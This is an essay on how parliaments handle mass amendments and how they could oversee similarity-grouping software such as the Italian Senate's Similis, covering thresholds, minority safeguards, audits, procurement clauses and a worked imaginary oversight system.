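Opposition senators worried about the precedent. Vito Crimi of the Five Star Movement asked who would set the limit next time, since a president with only a few hours could decide that 100 amendments were too many. Loredana De Petris, from a small left-wing party, added that the committee responsible for interpreting the rules no longer met. Grasso replied that the number of amendments was objectively abnormal and pointed out that the Five Star Movement had tabled 117.

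Luigi Zanda, who led the governing Democratic Party's senators, supported Grasso and also wanted to require a handwritten signature on every amendment. Calderoli would have needed 13 years to sign his amendments at five seconds each, so the rule would have stopped him without anyone having to judge how many amendments were too many.

Grasso was right that no chamber could work through so many amendments, and considering them would also have taken time from other opposition senators. But Crimi's objection is still valid, because Grasso's ruling didn't set a number that future presidents would have to respect.

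### Obstruction with newer tools

The Italian Senate already had this experience when it warned COSAC in 2026 that AI could be misused for obstruction. The later cases are much smaller. In December 2023, an opposition group in Sicily's regional assembly used AI software to write amendments to the budget. Some differed from others only by a synonym, according to Verrigno. Officials recognised them from experience, and the chair of the budget committee ruled them inadmissible because they would have changed nothing.

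In autumn 2023, Canada's Conservatives proposed nearly 20,000 amendments to Bill C-50, on jobs in the move to clean energy. The radio station CJME reported that the governing Liberals accused the Conservatives of using AI, which the Conservatives denied. A Conservative member later told the House that colleagues in the party's office had written the amendments, according to the debate record on openparliament.ca (2024). The number of amendments alone doesn't show whether AI was used, because a simple template program could also produce 20,000.

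The European Parliament's AI-written amendments of 2026 are a different matter, since the accounts of them do not allege obstruction.

Language models could make obstruction harder to detect. Similarity tools work best on the nearly identical texts that a template produces, but a language model can word the same demand in many ways. Varied wording is a known weakness of Similis, the Italian Senate's tool. A chamber could respond by lowering the similarity threshold, but the tool would then also group together more of the opposition's serious amendments.

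### How chambers reduce the number of votes

By April 2024, 207 proposed changes to Bill C-50 had reached the full House. In a ruling published by Canada's House of Commons (2024), the Speaker left out 70 of them because they were similar and affected the same lines. Where a party had submitted several slight variations on one change, he could select just one. He grouped the other 137 for debate and voting. Members still expected to vote for up to 15 hours.

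Italy has a procedure nicknamed the *canguro*, or kangaroo, because it lets the chamber jump over amendments. The presiding officer can put to the vote the part that several amendments have in common, and if the chamber rejects that part, all of those amendments fall.

Approving one amendment can also make others fall. On 30 September 2015, the day after Grasso's ruling, the Senate was considering an amendment by Roberto Cociancich, a governing-party senator, that rewrote the first article of the reform. If it passed, the other amendments to the article would fall, and with them 19 secret votes, Blitz Quotidiano reported. Calderoli called this an attack on democracy. Senators can vote against their own government in a secret vote without being identified, so the procedure could also protect the government from a minority inside its own party.

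As far as the records show, no similarity score decided the Canadian selection or the Cociancich dispute. But if a chamber uses such a score to prepare decisions like these, the score's threshold has a political effect.

### How a threshold can change the result

Suppose an opposition party tables 40 amendments to the renting bill, all modelled on "Landlords must give student tenants three months' notice before eviction". There is one for each notice period from three to twelve months for each of four kinds of tenant: student, disabled, elderly and pregnant. Two amendments about the same kind of tenant differ in one word out of ten, so they score 0.9 on a simple word comparison. Two that differ in both the tenant and the period score 0.8.

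At a threshold of 0.9, the tool can put the ten amendments on disabled tenants in one group and each of the other three kinds in its own group. At 0.8, it puts all 40 amendments in a single group.

Suppose that 55 of the chamber's 100 members support longer notice for disabled tenants, but only 40 support it for the other three kinds of tenant. If the amendments are in four groups and the chamber votes on the common part of each, disabled tenants get longer notice. If the amendments are in one group, the chamber votes once on longer notice for all four kinds. The proposal fails by 40 votes to 60, and the ten amendments on disabled tenants fail with the rest.

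The higher threshold does not guarantee a sensible result either. The tool could also meet it by grouping the amendments by period, which would make ten groups of four. Nobody can tell from the scores which arrangement is better, so somebody has to read the amendments and decide which difference matters.

### Who sets the threshold

Developers from the Italian Senate and a public research institute chose the threshold that Similis uses. *Clustering Similar Amendments at the Italian Senate* (Agnoloni, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) explains that every two amendments in a group must score at least 0.8 for similarity. The developers found that this value worked best and fixed it so that clerks would not have to adjust it for each bill.

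The developers tested the tool on two bills whose amendments committee staff had grouped by hand. On their measure of agreement, 1 means the tool and the staff made identical groups, and 0 means they agreed no more than by chance. The tool scored 0.95 on one bill but only 0.71 on the other, which had many short amendments deleting different provisions in almost the same words. When the developers made the tool treat each reference to a provision as a single unit, the lower score rose to 0.87. The test did not compare results by party.

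A later Senate design, described in the IPU's *Amendment and legislative text similarity assessment tool* (2024), lets staff change the settings and rerun the tool if they are unhappy with the groups. The Chamber of Deputies' design, described in the IPU's *Computation of amendment similarity scores* (2024), uses a "predetermined threshold" but does not specify who sets it. None of these documents gives the parties a role in choosing the threshold or a way to contest it.

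A fixed threshold is harder to abuse because nobody can lower it for a difficult bill. An adjustable one lets clerks correct bad groups, but a presiding officer in a hurry could ask them for broader groups. A chamber could combine the advantages by having a cross-party committee approve a standard threshold and letting clerks split or merge groups, as long as they record the reason and tell every party before the vote.

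### Safeguards for the minority

Publishing the groups before the vote is the easiest safeguard. In the Canadian case, the Speaker listed the proposals he had left out, and members could consult the voting pattern at the table. In the renting example, publication would let the opposition see that its amendments on disabled tenants were in a group of 40 and ask for a separate vote.

The Italian Senate has released the code of Similis and publishes its amendments in machine-readable form, with the names of the senators who signed them, so a party with a programmer can also check the tool by rerunning the grouping itself. Someone who wants to obstruct a bill can use the same code to reword amendments until they score just below 0.8. This is a real drawback, but keeping the code secret would mainly hurt parties that want to check the tool honestly.

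Members can sometimes appeal a decision. Italian deputies can use an app to appeal against a ruling that an amendment is inadmissible, and the president may let the full Chamber decide, but Verrigno says such appeals are very rare. The same right might not cover a bad group, because grouping is a different decision from admissibility. An appeal to the plenary gives the minority only weak protection, since the majority decides it. An appeal to the presiding officer is quicker and works well for honest mistakes, but much depends on whether the opposition trusts that officer.

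Some parliaments reserve committee chairs for the opposition. In the House of Commons, a member of the official opposition must chair the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. An opposition member chairs the committee that supervises AI in Italy's Chamber of Deputies. A chair can put a tool on the agenda and question the people who run it, but the other members can outvote her.

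The right to call an inquiry is stronger. Under Article 44 of Germany's Basic Law, the Bundestag must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members ask for one. After the 2013 election, the opposition had 127 of 631 seats, which was too few. The Bundestag temporarily changed its rules so that 120 members were enough, but this depended on the majority's goodwill. An inquiry can also take months, so it suits a suspected pattern over many bills better than one bad group.

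A guaranteed vote would help more on the day. When there are very many amendments, party groups in Italy's Chamber of Deputies can mark some of their own for a vote. In the renting example, the party could mark its amendment on four months' notice for disabled tenants, and the Chamber would vote on it whatever its similarity score. The party would have to choose its priorities, but could get a vote on them without first winning an argument about the software.

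### Neutral staff and a majority that benefits

The events of 2015 support the view that neutral staff are enough. Senate staff put even Calderoli's amendments in order, so Grasso had to reject them openly instead of blaming technical difficulties. Staff also depend on every party's trust, and a fixed threshold applies to all parties.

Applying the same grouping threshold to all amendments can still affect the parties unequally. If the opposition tables 900 of 1,000 amendments, it will usually lose far more separate votes than the majority when the threshold is lowered. The government can also put many changes into one large amendment, which leaves little to group. Staff can apply the threshold impartially, but they have no mandate to decide whether the result is fair.

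A majority party that expects to return to opposition has a reason to keep the rules fair, so critics are too pessimistic about such parties when they argue that overseers from the majority will not look for errors that benefit their own side. In 2022 the Democratic Party, which had supported Grasso's ruling, went into opposition, and Calderoli became a minister. However, a party may give less weight to the next election when it has to pass a bill that night.

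The critics are more convincing when they discuss which errors overseers will hear about. If a tool groups too few amendments, the majority loses hours and complains immediately. If it groups too many, the majority saves time, and only the members denied a separate vote have a reason to object. Even honest overseers could respond to the majority's complaints by gradually lowering the threshold for grouping amendments. No parliament is known to have measured whether this happens, but the incentive is strong enough to justify giving the minority its own right to a check. Staff could still run the tool, but a quarter of the members could demand an independent test.

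### Data that would show a partisan effect

The chamber would need to record who tabled each amendment, which group of amendments the tool proposed putting it in, which group staff finally chose, and whether it got its own vote. A simple comparison between parties would not be enough because, as with written questions, one party may table repetitive amendments more often.

A fairer test would use only amendments that experienced clerks judge to be different from all the others, without seeing party names or the tool's groups. If the tool had still grouped 15% of the opposition's amendments in this test and 5% of the majority's, the chamber should investigate. The auditor should also check how many groups the errors came from, because one bad group of 40 amendments could account for the whole difference.

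The auditor could then rerun the tool with several thresholds. If, for example, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 would have given the opposition 60 more votes and the majority two more, that would show that the choice of threshold mattered politically, though not that the tool was biased. The auditor should also compare how often staff agreed to split a group when each side asked. A difference could come from political pressure even if the software treated both sides alike.

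Opposition amendments usually fail, so counting only the laws that might have changed would miss most of the effect. When an amendment loses its separate vote, voters also lose a record of where their representatives stood on it. Researchers could run Similis on the Italian Senate's published amendments to estimate how many separate votes each party would have lost at each threshold. To find out how many each party actually lost, they would also need the Senate's records of how staff changed the groups.

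## One tool followed through a complete system of oversight

Officials, a committee of members and an outside auditor can all oversee the same tool under binding rules if each does a different part of the work. No parliament appears to have such a complete system, so the example here is imaginary. A chamber of 100 members receives 6,000 amendments a year and wants to buy software that groups them by similarity.

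| Step | Who acts, and with what existing power | Rule change needed | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry | The administration, which can already publish what it uses | No tool may affect procedure without an entry | A tool that members have never heard of |
| Contract | The governing board, which controls purchases | None | A supplier that refuses access to logs or tests |
| Test on past bills | The amendments office, which can already try out software | The committee must see the results first | Errors that were predictable before the first real bill |
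| Approval | A committee, which can already hold hearings and advise | Power to approve the tool and its threshold for a fixed term | A threshold that no elected member chose |
| Marked list of amendments | The presiding officer, who already issues the list | A minimum time between publication and the vote | A bad group that members notice too late |
| Reconsideration | A second clerk, for the presiding officer, who can already correct the list | A right for members to demand it | A single wrong group |
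| Log and audit | An auditor whom the board invites | Regular audits and a public report to the chamber | Errors that nobody complained about |
| Test after an update | The amendments office and the committee | Approval covers one version only | An update that makes the tool worse |
| Expiry | The committee, which sets its own agenda | Approval lapses unless the committee renews it | A tool that stays in use out of habit |

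Officials could start on the register, the contract and the tests without a rule change. The new rules are meant to stop them skipping a step when they are busy.

### A register that members can rely on

The chamber's register entry would fit on one page and list the tool's purpose, supplier, version and threshold, the date of its last test, and the official responsible for it, such as the head of the amendments office.

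Governments have found it hard to keep such registers complete. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 Dutch government organisations were using or had used. Only 5% of these systems were in the public register. The register grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to a minister's letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). The minister saw no need yet for a legal duty to register, but asked government auditors to check the quality and completeness of the entries. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wanted a legal duty and reported in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025) that more than half of the municipalities had registered nothing.

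The British government's register had 125 records by April 2026. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government met its target of publishing a record of every relevant tool it had identified in its departments, but the target left out the public bodies attached to them. The guidance for the register, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), is meant for tools used in decisions that affect members of the public, so a parliament that copied it word for word could leave out its amendment software.

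A parliament has far fewer tools than a government, so it has a better chance of listing them all. It could also tell its IT unit not to connect a tool to the amendment system until the tool's entry in the list is public. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that organisations have an incentive to rate their systems as low-risk, so the parliament should require an entry for any tool that can affect procedure, whatever its rating.

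The Australian parliament already publishes something similar. The Department of the Senate's *AI transparency statement* names the Clerk Assistant (Table) as the department's chief AI officer and the Usher of the Black Rod, another senior official, as the person accountable for AI, so a senator knows whom to ask. A working group keeps a central register of AI uses for all the parliamentary departments. But the statement describes the department's AI use in general terms, mainly as features of Microsoft products, and an entry for amendment software would have to be much more specific.

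Publishing a statement also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) summarises a study of such statements across the Australian government, which varied widely in quality and very few of which had the clear, direct link that official advice recommends. The chamber could solve this by linking to the register from every list of amendments. It should also keep old versions of each entry, because a member who disputes a decision from March needs to know what the entry contained then. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes an outside project that saves successive versions of the Australian government's statements.

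### What to put in the contract

The governing board has the most influence over the supplier before it signs the contract. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) would give it much of what it needs, although the Commission calls them a working document and not its official position. Under these clauses, the supplier must test the system against measures and thresholds that the two sides define beforehand, and in the chamber's own environment if the chamber asks. The chamber may audit the supplier once a year, use an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. It pays the auditor, and also covers the supplier's reasonable costs unless the audit reveals a breach.

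The clauses on logs need more care. In the standard wording, the supplier keeps the logs under its control and hands them over when the contract ends. The chamber should insist on the optional real-time access, because a member who loses a separate vote can't wait three years for the log. The chamber also has to record for itself whether a clerk accepted, split or merged each group, since the supplier's software may store only the groups it proposed.

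The Commission wrote these clauses for high-risk AI, and amendment software is not on the EU's high-risk list. There is a lighter version for other systems, but Sanchez-Graells points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that it has no default clauses on registers or audits. A board that picked the version matching the tool's legal class could therefore have no right to an audit. The board would do better to use the full version voluntarily.

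The law firm Mallesons, discussing similar Australian clauses in *The DTA's model AI clauses*, warns that suppliers may pass the cost of keeping records on to customers. Under those clauses, the supplier's duty to provide records ends when it stops using AI for the customer, so the chamber should copy the logs regularly.

The board should also make the contract end when the committee's approval does. Otherwise the chamber could go on paying for a tool it is no longer allowed to use. An optional clause in the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* helps with this by giving a cloud service a fixed term that only the buyer can extend. The template also has a "circuit breaker" clause on intervening in the system or disengaging it.

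### The test on past bills

The Italian Senate's comparison of Similis with the groups its staff made is the best model for the next step. It covered two bills with 1,906 amendments in all. For the larger bill, staff put 762 of the 1,247 amendments into 266 groups, more than half of them pairs, and left the other 485 ungrouped.

Agnoloni and colleagues report that the tool scored 0.71 on that bill by one measure but only 0.35 by another common one. The second measure counts pairs of amendments, so a large wrong group lowers the score a lot. For example, 20 unrelated amendments in one group make 190 wrong pairs. A supplier that could choose the measure after the test would choose the flattering one, so the chamber should choose it beforehand. It should also ask for a figure that members can understand, such as how many amendments would wrongly have lost their separate vote.

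Some amendments with different effects had identical texts. An amendment deleting article 3 and one deleting article 9 can both read "Delete the article", because the Senate's system stores the article's number separately. The developers' fix for references to provisions made almost no difference on the smaller bill, so they might never have found that weakness if they had tested only that bill. The imaginary chamber should test the tool on bills of different kinds and include cases designed to confuse it, such as identical deletions aimed at different articles.

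Suppose the chamber tests its tool on 1,000 past amendments, and two clerks agree that 400 of them are unlike any other. The committee has allowed the tool to wrongly group at most 1% of these, or four. It wrongly groups 12. The supplier corrects how the software handles references, and the tool then makes three such errors on a fresh set of 400 that the supplier has not seen.

### Approval with an end date

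The committee then approves this version of the tool, with a threshold of 0.8, for two years. A Dutch member of parliament made a similar proposal for government algorithms in April 2024, in a text published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. New high-impact algorithms that process personal data would go before parliament in advance, because members otherwise debate them only after something has gone wrong.

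Parliaments already put end dates on procedural experiments. In October 2022, the House of Commons agreed to let members with a serious long-term illness or injury vote by proxy, meaning that a colleague votes for them. The motion, in Parallel Parliament's *Voting by Proxy (Amendment and Extension)* (2022), made this a pilot and required the Procedure Committee to review it by 17 March 2023. According to a press notice on Wired-Gov, the pilot was due to end on 30 April, which gave the House six weeks to act on the review. The committee called the pilot a success and recommended making it permanent, with some changes.

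The House extended the arrangement, but only until the end of that Parliament. In May 2024, the prime minister called an election while the House of Commons Procedure Committee was still consulting on a further extension. In its letter *Proxy Voting Arrangements* (2024), the committee warned the Leader of the House that the scheme would lapse within days. By September 2025, members were using proxy votes in the new Parliament, and the committee was planning another review.

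The end dates made the House reconsider the scheme, but one of them fell at a bad moment. To avoid this, if an approval would expire around an election, the imaginary chamber could extend it until three months after members choose a new committee. It could also require a review three months before every other end date, so that nobody has to decide in the middle of a large bill.

A committee can also start to renew approvals without thinking. The IPU advises parliaments to define criteria for decommissioning an AI system. The committee could decide now that it will not renew the tool's approval if the audit finds an error rate above 2%, or if clerks have to change more than one group in five by hand. It could still change its mind in two years, but it would have to explain why.

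### From the marked list to the yearly report

When the first bill arrives, the published list has a letter beside each group: T if the tool proposed it and a clerk accepted it, C if a clerk changed the proposal, and H if staff grouped the amendments by hand. The list has to appear at least 16 hours before the vote. The presiding officer can shorten this period for an urgent bill, but has to announce the change.

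A member who objects to a group of amendments can demand that a second clerk reconsider it without having seen the tool's output. In the Italian Senate's software, as Agnoloni and colleagues describe it, the groups appear in a coloured column on the main amendment screen, so anyone who opens the list sees them. The chamber would need a version of the screen without that column, and a clerk on every shift who uses only that version. She should get the disputed amendments in random order, mixed with a few others on the same subject, and group them from scratch. If her colleagues asked her whether the group was wrong, she could easily guess what the tool had proposed.

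Once a year, the auditor draws a random sample from the log and measures the error rate, and the governing board sends the report to the whole chamber. If the administration discovers an error serious enough to have deprived an amendment of its separate vote, it has to tell every party within five working days.

### When the supplier changes the model

Eight months later, the supplier announces a better model. The Commission's model clauses allow a new audit for a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the supplier's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A supplier could argue that a routine update does not qualify. The chamber's contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice of every model change, say 60 days ahead, and to provide a test copy.

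The Italian Senate's experiment with a replacement for Similis shows why claims of improvement need checking. Sajeva, Iannucci and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering Amendments with Semantic Embeddings*, compared the new system, CLAMSE, with Similis on the larger of the two bills. CLAMSE scored 0.73 and Similis 0.71. But the comparison used the score Similis had before its developers improved how it treats references. The improved version had already scored 0.87 on nearly the same amendments. A committee that saw only the newer comparison could have approved replacing Similis with a worse system.

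The experiment suggests further things to test. CLAMSE could process only about the first 512 word pieces of an amendment, so it cut off the end of roughly 3% of amendments and would have missed an exception in the last sentence of any of these. Its score also fell to 0.54 when the researchers left web formatting codes in the text. A change in how the chamber publishes amendments could therefore worsen a tool's results even if the supplier changes nothing, so it should also trigger a new test.

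An update can also make the threshold the committee approved meaningless. Similis uses a fixed threshold of 0.8, but CLAMSE chooses a new one for each bill. Even the same threshold of 0.8 can represent different degrees of similarity in two models, because each model measures similarity in its own way. The committee should therefore approve a threshold only for a named version, together with its test results.

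If the new model passes the same test, the responsible official can switch to it and inform the committee, which may object. If it fails, staff keep using the old version until the supplier retires it, then group amendments by hand. But staff install urgent security fixes immediately and run the test within a week.

### A wrong group found before the vote

Suppose the renting bill comes to a vote at 2 p.m. on a Wednesday. As in the earlier example, the tool has put all 40 amendments on longer notice into one group, although 55 members support longer notice for disabled tenants and only 40 support it for other tenants. A tired clerk has accepted this grouping.

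The list goes online at 6 p.m. on Tuesday with a T beside the group. A member's assistant notices the problem, and the member demands reconsideration that evening. On Wednesday morning the second clerk sorts the 40 amendments into four groups, one for each kind of tenant. The presiding officer corrects the list at 11 a.m. and tells every party. In the afternoon, an amendment giving disabled tenants longer notice passes by 55 votes to 45.

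The member has lost nothing, and the correction took about an hour of a clerk's time. Staff should then search the list for other groups with the same fault, because their sponsors' assistants may not have noticed it.

If the member notices the mistake only after voting has begun, the presiding officer can still move the group to later in the sitting. The mistake is harder to fix once the chamber has rejected the group. The bill may have another stage, in this chamber or a second one, but the usual ban on reopening settled points could stop her from proposing the amendment again. The rules would need an exception for amendments that were denied a separate vote because of an error.

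In a few countries, a court can also act before the final vote. In July 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court stopped the Bundestag from voting that week on a heating law, after Thomas Heilmann, a member, complained that members had too little time to study it. The court did not decide whether he was right, and the case did not involve software. But a German member who received a list of several thousand grouped amendments an hour before the vote could make a similar argument.

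### The same error found after the law has passed

Now suppose nobody notices the error on Tuesday evening. The chamber rejects the whole group by 40 votes to 60 and passes the bill. Nine months later, the auditor finds the error in the annual sample.

The law will usually stand. British courts would not examine the mistake. A member of the Bundestag could ask the Constitutional Court to declare that the chamber had violated her rights, if she applied within six months of learning what had happened, but the declaration would not by itself strike down the law. Many countries have a quick way to correct printing errors in laws, but it doesn't help here because the published text is exactly what the chamber adopted.

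The remaining remedy is a new vote, which the rules could guarantee the member within three months on a short bill containing the lost proposal. The majority might reject the bill, since members can change their minds in nine months. Even if it passed, it would come too late for disabled tenants who had already left their homes after two months' notice. Making it retroactive would be unfair to landlords who had followed the law.

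The chamber also can't prove that the error changed the result. Members voted on all 40 amendments together, so there is no record of how they would have voted on disabled tenants alone. The auditor should report how many separate votes the error prevented and leave open how they would have gone.

The log is still useful because it records which version and threshold produced the group. Staff can rerun that version on every bill since its approval to look for the same fault, and the committee can suspend it in the meantime. None of this repairs the renting law, so the chamber should put more effort into the hours before a vote than into the annual audit, even though the audit gives better statistics.

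### How much work it would take

The hours below are rough guesses for the imaginary chamber, and a real one should replace them with its own.

| Task | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Write and update the register entry | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Test the tool on 1,000 past amendments | 80 | 0 |
| Prepare papers for the committee | 20 | 20 |
| Reconsider 60 groups | 20 | 20 |
| Check that the log is complete | 10 | 10 |
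| Audit 300 amendments and write the report | 80 | 80 |
| Test two updates | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 248 | 162 |

Most of the work in the initial test is the clerks' grouping of amendments. Two clerks who each spend two minutes on each of 1,000 amendments need 67 hours between them, and settling their disagreements takes another 13. The total for the first year is less than a sixth of one full-time job. Two two-hour meetings of twelve committee members would add 48 hours of members' time. The supplier would probably charge extra for the marked list and the screen without groups.

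With 6,000 amendments a year, the tool has to save about 2.5 minutes of staff time per amendment to make up for these hours in the first year, and 1.6 minutes after that. This seems achievable if clerks now compare amendments by hand. The hours saved are also more useful than the hours spent, because clerks can do most of the oversight in a quiet month, while the tool saves them time on the night before a vote.

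### A reduced version for small parliaments

A parliament with 400 amendments a year can't spread the cost this way. If the tool saved two minutes on each amendment, it would save about 13 hours a year.

Such a parliament could simplify most of the steps. It could list all its tools on one web page, and its governing board could approve them, with approval lapsing after each election. One clerk could test the tool on 200 past amendments in about seven hours. The national audit office, or a clerk from another parliament that works in the same language, could check a sample every two years. The IPU collects templates and guides, including a model policy on generative AI, which would save some drafting.

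The marked list and the right to reconsideration should stay, because they take little time and work before the vote. Any colleague who has not opened the tool could act as the second clerk. Altogether, this version might take 20 hours in the first year, which is still more than the tool saves. A small parliament should probably keep grouping amendments by hand, unless they all tend to arrive on the same night.

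### A lighter check for transcription

Transcription software needs less oversight even in a large parliament, as long as people correct the drafts and members can request corrections to the record. The chamber would still list the tool in the register and put a named official in charge, but it could do without committee approval and a second clerk.

Once a year, and after each update, staff could compare the published record with the audio for 20 five-minute segments. These 100 minutes would contain about 13,000 words at 130 words a minute. Checking them would take about five hours if it took three times as long as listening. The segments should include members with strong regional accents and members speaking a second language. Staff should count only errors that change the meaning, such as a missing "not", and report separately those that the software introduced and reporters failed to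 correct.

The presiding officer's rulings and ministers' explanations of what a bill means deserve a full check against the audio every time. If the chamber wants to publish the software's text without correction by reporters, it should first ask the committee for approval, as with the amendment tool.
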